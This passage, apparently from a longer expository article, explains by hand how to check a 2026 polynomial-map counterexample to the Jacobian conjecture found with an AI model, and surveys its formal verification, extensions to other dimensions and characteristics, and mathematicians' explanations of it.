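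The two formats differ most when a prompt uses a finite test in place of a general claim. A Lean version of the Diophantine problem could directly require infinitely many solutions. It would need neither the threshold of 10⁵⁰ nor the rule about different x, and it would accept a proof that constructs no solutions. The genus-2 problem would change much less, because its Lean statement would still have to require a squarefree polynomial of degree 6. Without that requirement, y² = (x³ + 1)² would qualify, since it has more than 642 rational points.

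## Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted three polynomials that refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He said he had found them with the company's model Claude Fable 5. A patient reader can check the counterexample by hand, without a specially written verifier or a Lean proof.

A polynomial map turns n numbers into n numbers, with each output a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian matrix lists how fast each output changes with each input, and the determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map over the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if this determinant is a nonzero constant. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and its inverse is (x, y) → (x, y − x²).

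The converse is easy to prove. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, their Jacobian determinants multiply to 1, and polynomials whose product is 1 must be constants.

### What each condition excludes

Each condition in the conjecture excludes simple maps that would otherwise refute it:

| Condition | Map that it excludes | Determinant | Why there is no polynomial inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
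| The determinant is not zero | (x, y) → (x, 0) | 0 | All points with the same x have the same image |
| The map is polynomial | (x, y) → (eˣ, y · e⁻ˣ) | 1 | Adding 2πi to x does not change the image |
| The determinant is constant | x → x + x³ | 1 + 3x² | The inverse on the real numbers involves cube roots |
| The number system does not have characteristic p | x → x − xᵖ | 1 | The p points 0, 1, …, p − 1 all go to 0 |

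In characteristic p, where p is a prime, adding p copies of 1 gives 0. The derivative of xᵖ, p · xᵖ⁻¹, is therefore 0, so x − xᵖ has derivative 1.

Over the complex numbers, it would be enough for the third condition to require that the determinant never be zero, because a complex polynomial without zeros is constant, as Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Over the real numbers the two requirements differ. For example, the map x + x³ has derivative 1 + 3x², which is never zero but is not constant. This map has an inverse on the real numbers, though not a polynomial one, so one could still hope that every real polynomial map whose determinant is never zero has an inverse of some kind. But in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk constructed a polynomial map of the real plane whose determinant is never zero and that sends different points to the same image. Gao (2026),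 in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, calls this an early warning. It did not refute the Jacobian conjecture, because the determinant of Pinchuk's map is not constant.

The word "determinant" matters too, because mathematicians use "the Jacobian" for both the matrix and its determinant. If the whole matrix had to be constant, every output would be a linear expression plus a constant, and the conjecture would be trivially true.

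### Computing the determinant

Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 at every point. Expanding it directly takes a page of algebra, but a symmetry shortens the work. Replacing (x, y, z) by (tx, y/t, z/t²), for any nonzero t, changes the outputs to (f₁/t², f₂/t, t · f₃). Both changes multiply volume by 1/t², so the determinant is the same at the old and new points. When t = 1/x, the new point is (1, xy, x²z), so computing the determinant for x = 1 gives its value wherever x is not 0. A polynomial that equals −2 at all those points equals −2 everywhere.

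Let x = 1 and u = 1 + y. The third row of the matrix, which holds the derivatives of f₃, is then (2 − 6y − 3z, −3, −1). Adding a multiple of one column to another does not change a determinant. First subtract three times the third column from the second. Then add to the first column the new second column and 2 − 6y − 3z times the third. The rows become

(−u, A, u³), (−2, B, 3u²) and (0, 0, −1),

where A = 3u²z + 9u³ − 15u² + 2u + 1 and B = 6uz + 18u² − 30u + 4. The determinant is uB − 2A. Since 2A and uB agree in every term except that 2A has an extra 2, the result is −2.

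### Three points with the same image

A map with an inverse cannot send two points to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term with an x or a y vanishes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

These two points are enough to refute the conjecture. The symmetry with t = −1 gives a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), with the same image.

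One can also find such points without a search. The polynomial f₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), so it is zero when x = 0 or x²z = 2 − 3xy. For a target (p, q, 0), the first case gives exactly one point, (0, q, p − 4q²). In the second case, substituting 2 − 3xy for x²z reduces the other two equations to x²(q² − 16p) = 4, which has two solutions for x unless q² = 16p.

This equation also shows how a map can be invertible near every point but not as a whole. The target (−0.0001, 0, 0) has one preimage at each of x = 0, 50 and −50. As the target approaches (0, 0, 0), the last two move off to infinity, leaving (0, 0, 0) with only one preimage. The nonzero determinant prevents preimages from merging but, as Gao points out, does not prevent them from escaping to infinity.

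The factorisation of f₃ gives a second proof that the map has no polynomial inverse. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, explains that no output of an invertible polynomial map can factor. If G were the inverse, substituting it into f₃ would give a single variable, which is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials. This proof doesn't need a pair of points, but it depends on a short piece of theory.

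### Why the check needs no tolerance

The three polynomials have integer coefficients and the coordinates of the points are fractions, so every step is exact. Rounding cannot affect whether a coefficient in the determinant cancels or whether two images are equal.

A numerical check could accept a false counterexample even in one dimension, where the conjecture is true and easy to prove. Let f(x) = x + εx² with ε = 10⁻¹². Its derivative is 1 + 2εx, which differs from 1 by at most 2 · 10⁻¹¹ when x lies between −10 and 10. A program that sampled this range with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would accept the derivative as constant. Since f also maps both 0 and −10¹² to exactly 0, the program would report a counterexample. As with AlphaEvolve's clustered polygons, lowering the tolerance would not help, because a smaller ε would still pass. An exact algebraic check would reject the function because the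 term 2εx is not identically zero.

The check uses only the polynomials and the points, so mistakes in the commentary do not affect it. For example, *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the degree of f₃ as 5 when it is 4, and Tao at first miscounted the coefficients in a general determinant of this size.

### Other dimensions and other number systems

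To get a counterexample in four dimensions, one can add a fourth input w and return it unchanged:

(x, y, z, w) → (f₁, f₂, f₃, w).

The new row and column of the matrix contain a 1 where they meet and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is still −2. The three points still have the same image if they are given the same value of w. Repeating this step gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

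The padded map is a trivial extension, but it fully answers the question for n = 4, because the conjecture is about all polynomial maps. A request for an essentially four-dimensional counterexample would need a condition that rules out trivial extensions. Gao's condition is that no polynomial change of coordinates before and after the map can turn it into a lower-dimensional map with an added identity coordinate. Three of Gao's four-dimensional examples meet this condition.

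The same method cannot reduce the counterexample to dimension two, because none of its three outputs is just a copy of an input that could be dropped. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (November 2026) still lists dimension two as open. Any counterexample there would need a degree above 100, because T. T. Moh proved in 1983 that the conjecture holds in the plane for degrees up to 100.

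Van den Essen uses the polynomial x + x²y to show how two and three dimensions differ. The polynomial factors, so any map with a nonzero constant determinant that had it as an output would be a counterexample. Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that the conjecture holds in the plane whenever one of the two outputs has prime degree. Since x + x²y has degree 3, no such map exists in the plane. In three dimensions, a change of coordinates turns Alpöge's map into one that has x + x²y as an output.

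To repair the conjecture in characteristic p, Kossivi Adjamagbo proposed requiring that p not divide the degree of the map, which over the complex numbers is the number of preimages of a typical point. This excludes the known easy counterexample, x − xᵖ, which has degree p. Alpöge's map has degree 3, but its determinant is −2, which is 0 in characteristic 2, so it does not refute the repaired conjecture there. Huq-Kuruvilla modified it in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) to get a counterexample of degree 3 with determinant 1. *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (2026), by Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu, gives counterexamples to the repaired conjecture for every prime p and every dimension from two upwards.

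### How mathematicians checked and explained the map

The conjecture had a long history of false proofs. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* lists the famous twentieth-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose arguments contained subtle errors. Alpöge's map was much easier to check than those proofs. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the map with a few lines of Mathematica.

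Formal checks followed within a day or so. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. They report that a Lean version appeared on 20 July, which they give as the date of the announcement. Their Isabelle file defines polynomials as expressions built from constants and variables by addition, multiplication and powers, and proves that its rules for differentiating them give the usual derivatives. It also proves that the determinant is −2, that the three points are different and have the same image, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. The file covers the extension to higher dimensions as well.

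Checking the map does not explain why it exists. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the problem, told Fortune (2026) that one could check that the example was correct, but the magazine reported that he missed knowing the "why".

Tao published an explanation on 21 July, based on a geometric account that had already appeared online. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial L times a quadratic polynomial Q. Multiplying L and Q is therefore a three-to-one map. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by requiring that a quantity called the resultant equal 1. This also excludes the degenerate case where L and Q share a root, which is exactly when the resultant is zero.

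Since L and Q have no common root, a small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to L. The map is therefore invertible near every point, although it is three-to-one overall. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic reduces the problem to three dimensions. Surprisingly, for a suitable choice, three unrestricted coordinates describe all the remaining pairs (L, Q), with polynomial formulas in both directions. Tao verifies this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. In these coordinates, multiplication is Alpöge's map up to simple rescaling.

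It is less clear how hard the map was to find. Tao calculates that a map of degree seven could have a determinant with 1,329 nonconstant coefficients, all of which must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that brute force was unlikely to find the example. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg took a different view, arguing that there are many polynomials to check and that machines are good at checking them.

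The search looks much smaller than it does from Tao's numbers if it is limited to maps that have the symmetry used above and whose outputs have degrees of at most 7, 6 and 4. Such a map has 20 coefficients in total, and only 23 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish. But a searcher would first have to guess the symmetry and the degrees.

Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, later derived essentially the same map with elementary algebra by making the simplest choice at every step. But he had already seen Alpöge's example and used it to choose the form of the third output. He wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result took more than a one-line prompt.

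The certificate proves that the conjecture is false, but it does not show how much of the work the model did. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the example among recent AI successes and note that such announcements often leave out the number of failed attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance.

### Why the counterexample answered the question

Tao, Gao and van den Essen all accept the map as a refutation of the conjecture in three dimensions. The standard statement specifies the number system, the kind of map, the condition on the determinant and the kind of inverse, so nobody had to work out the intended meaning, as people had to with Erdős Problem 728. Ramos and colleagues expressed all of this in Isabelle with a few short definitions, which a reader can easily compare with the conjecture.

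As in the search for a magma that satisfies one law and violates another, the task's two requirements already exclude trivial objects. A counterexample must be a polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and no polynomial inverse. The identity map fails because it has a polynomial inverse, and a constant map fails because its Jacobian determinant is zero.

The map relies on points escaping to infinity, but changing the conjecture to exclude this would turn it into a known theorem. The change would be to require the map to be proper, meaning that the preimage of any bounded region is bounded. As Gao explains, standard topology already proves that a proper polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant is invertible. The difficulty had always been to determine whether a nonzero constant determinant was enough to keep preimages from escaping.

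The only ambiguity is the dimension. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and some mathematicians have used "Jacobian conjecture" for that case alone. A headline that calls the conjecture false is wrong for readers who use the name this way. Specialists avoid the confusion by stating the dimension. The conjecture is true for n = 1, open for n = 2 and false for every n ≥ 3.
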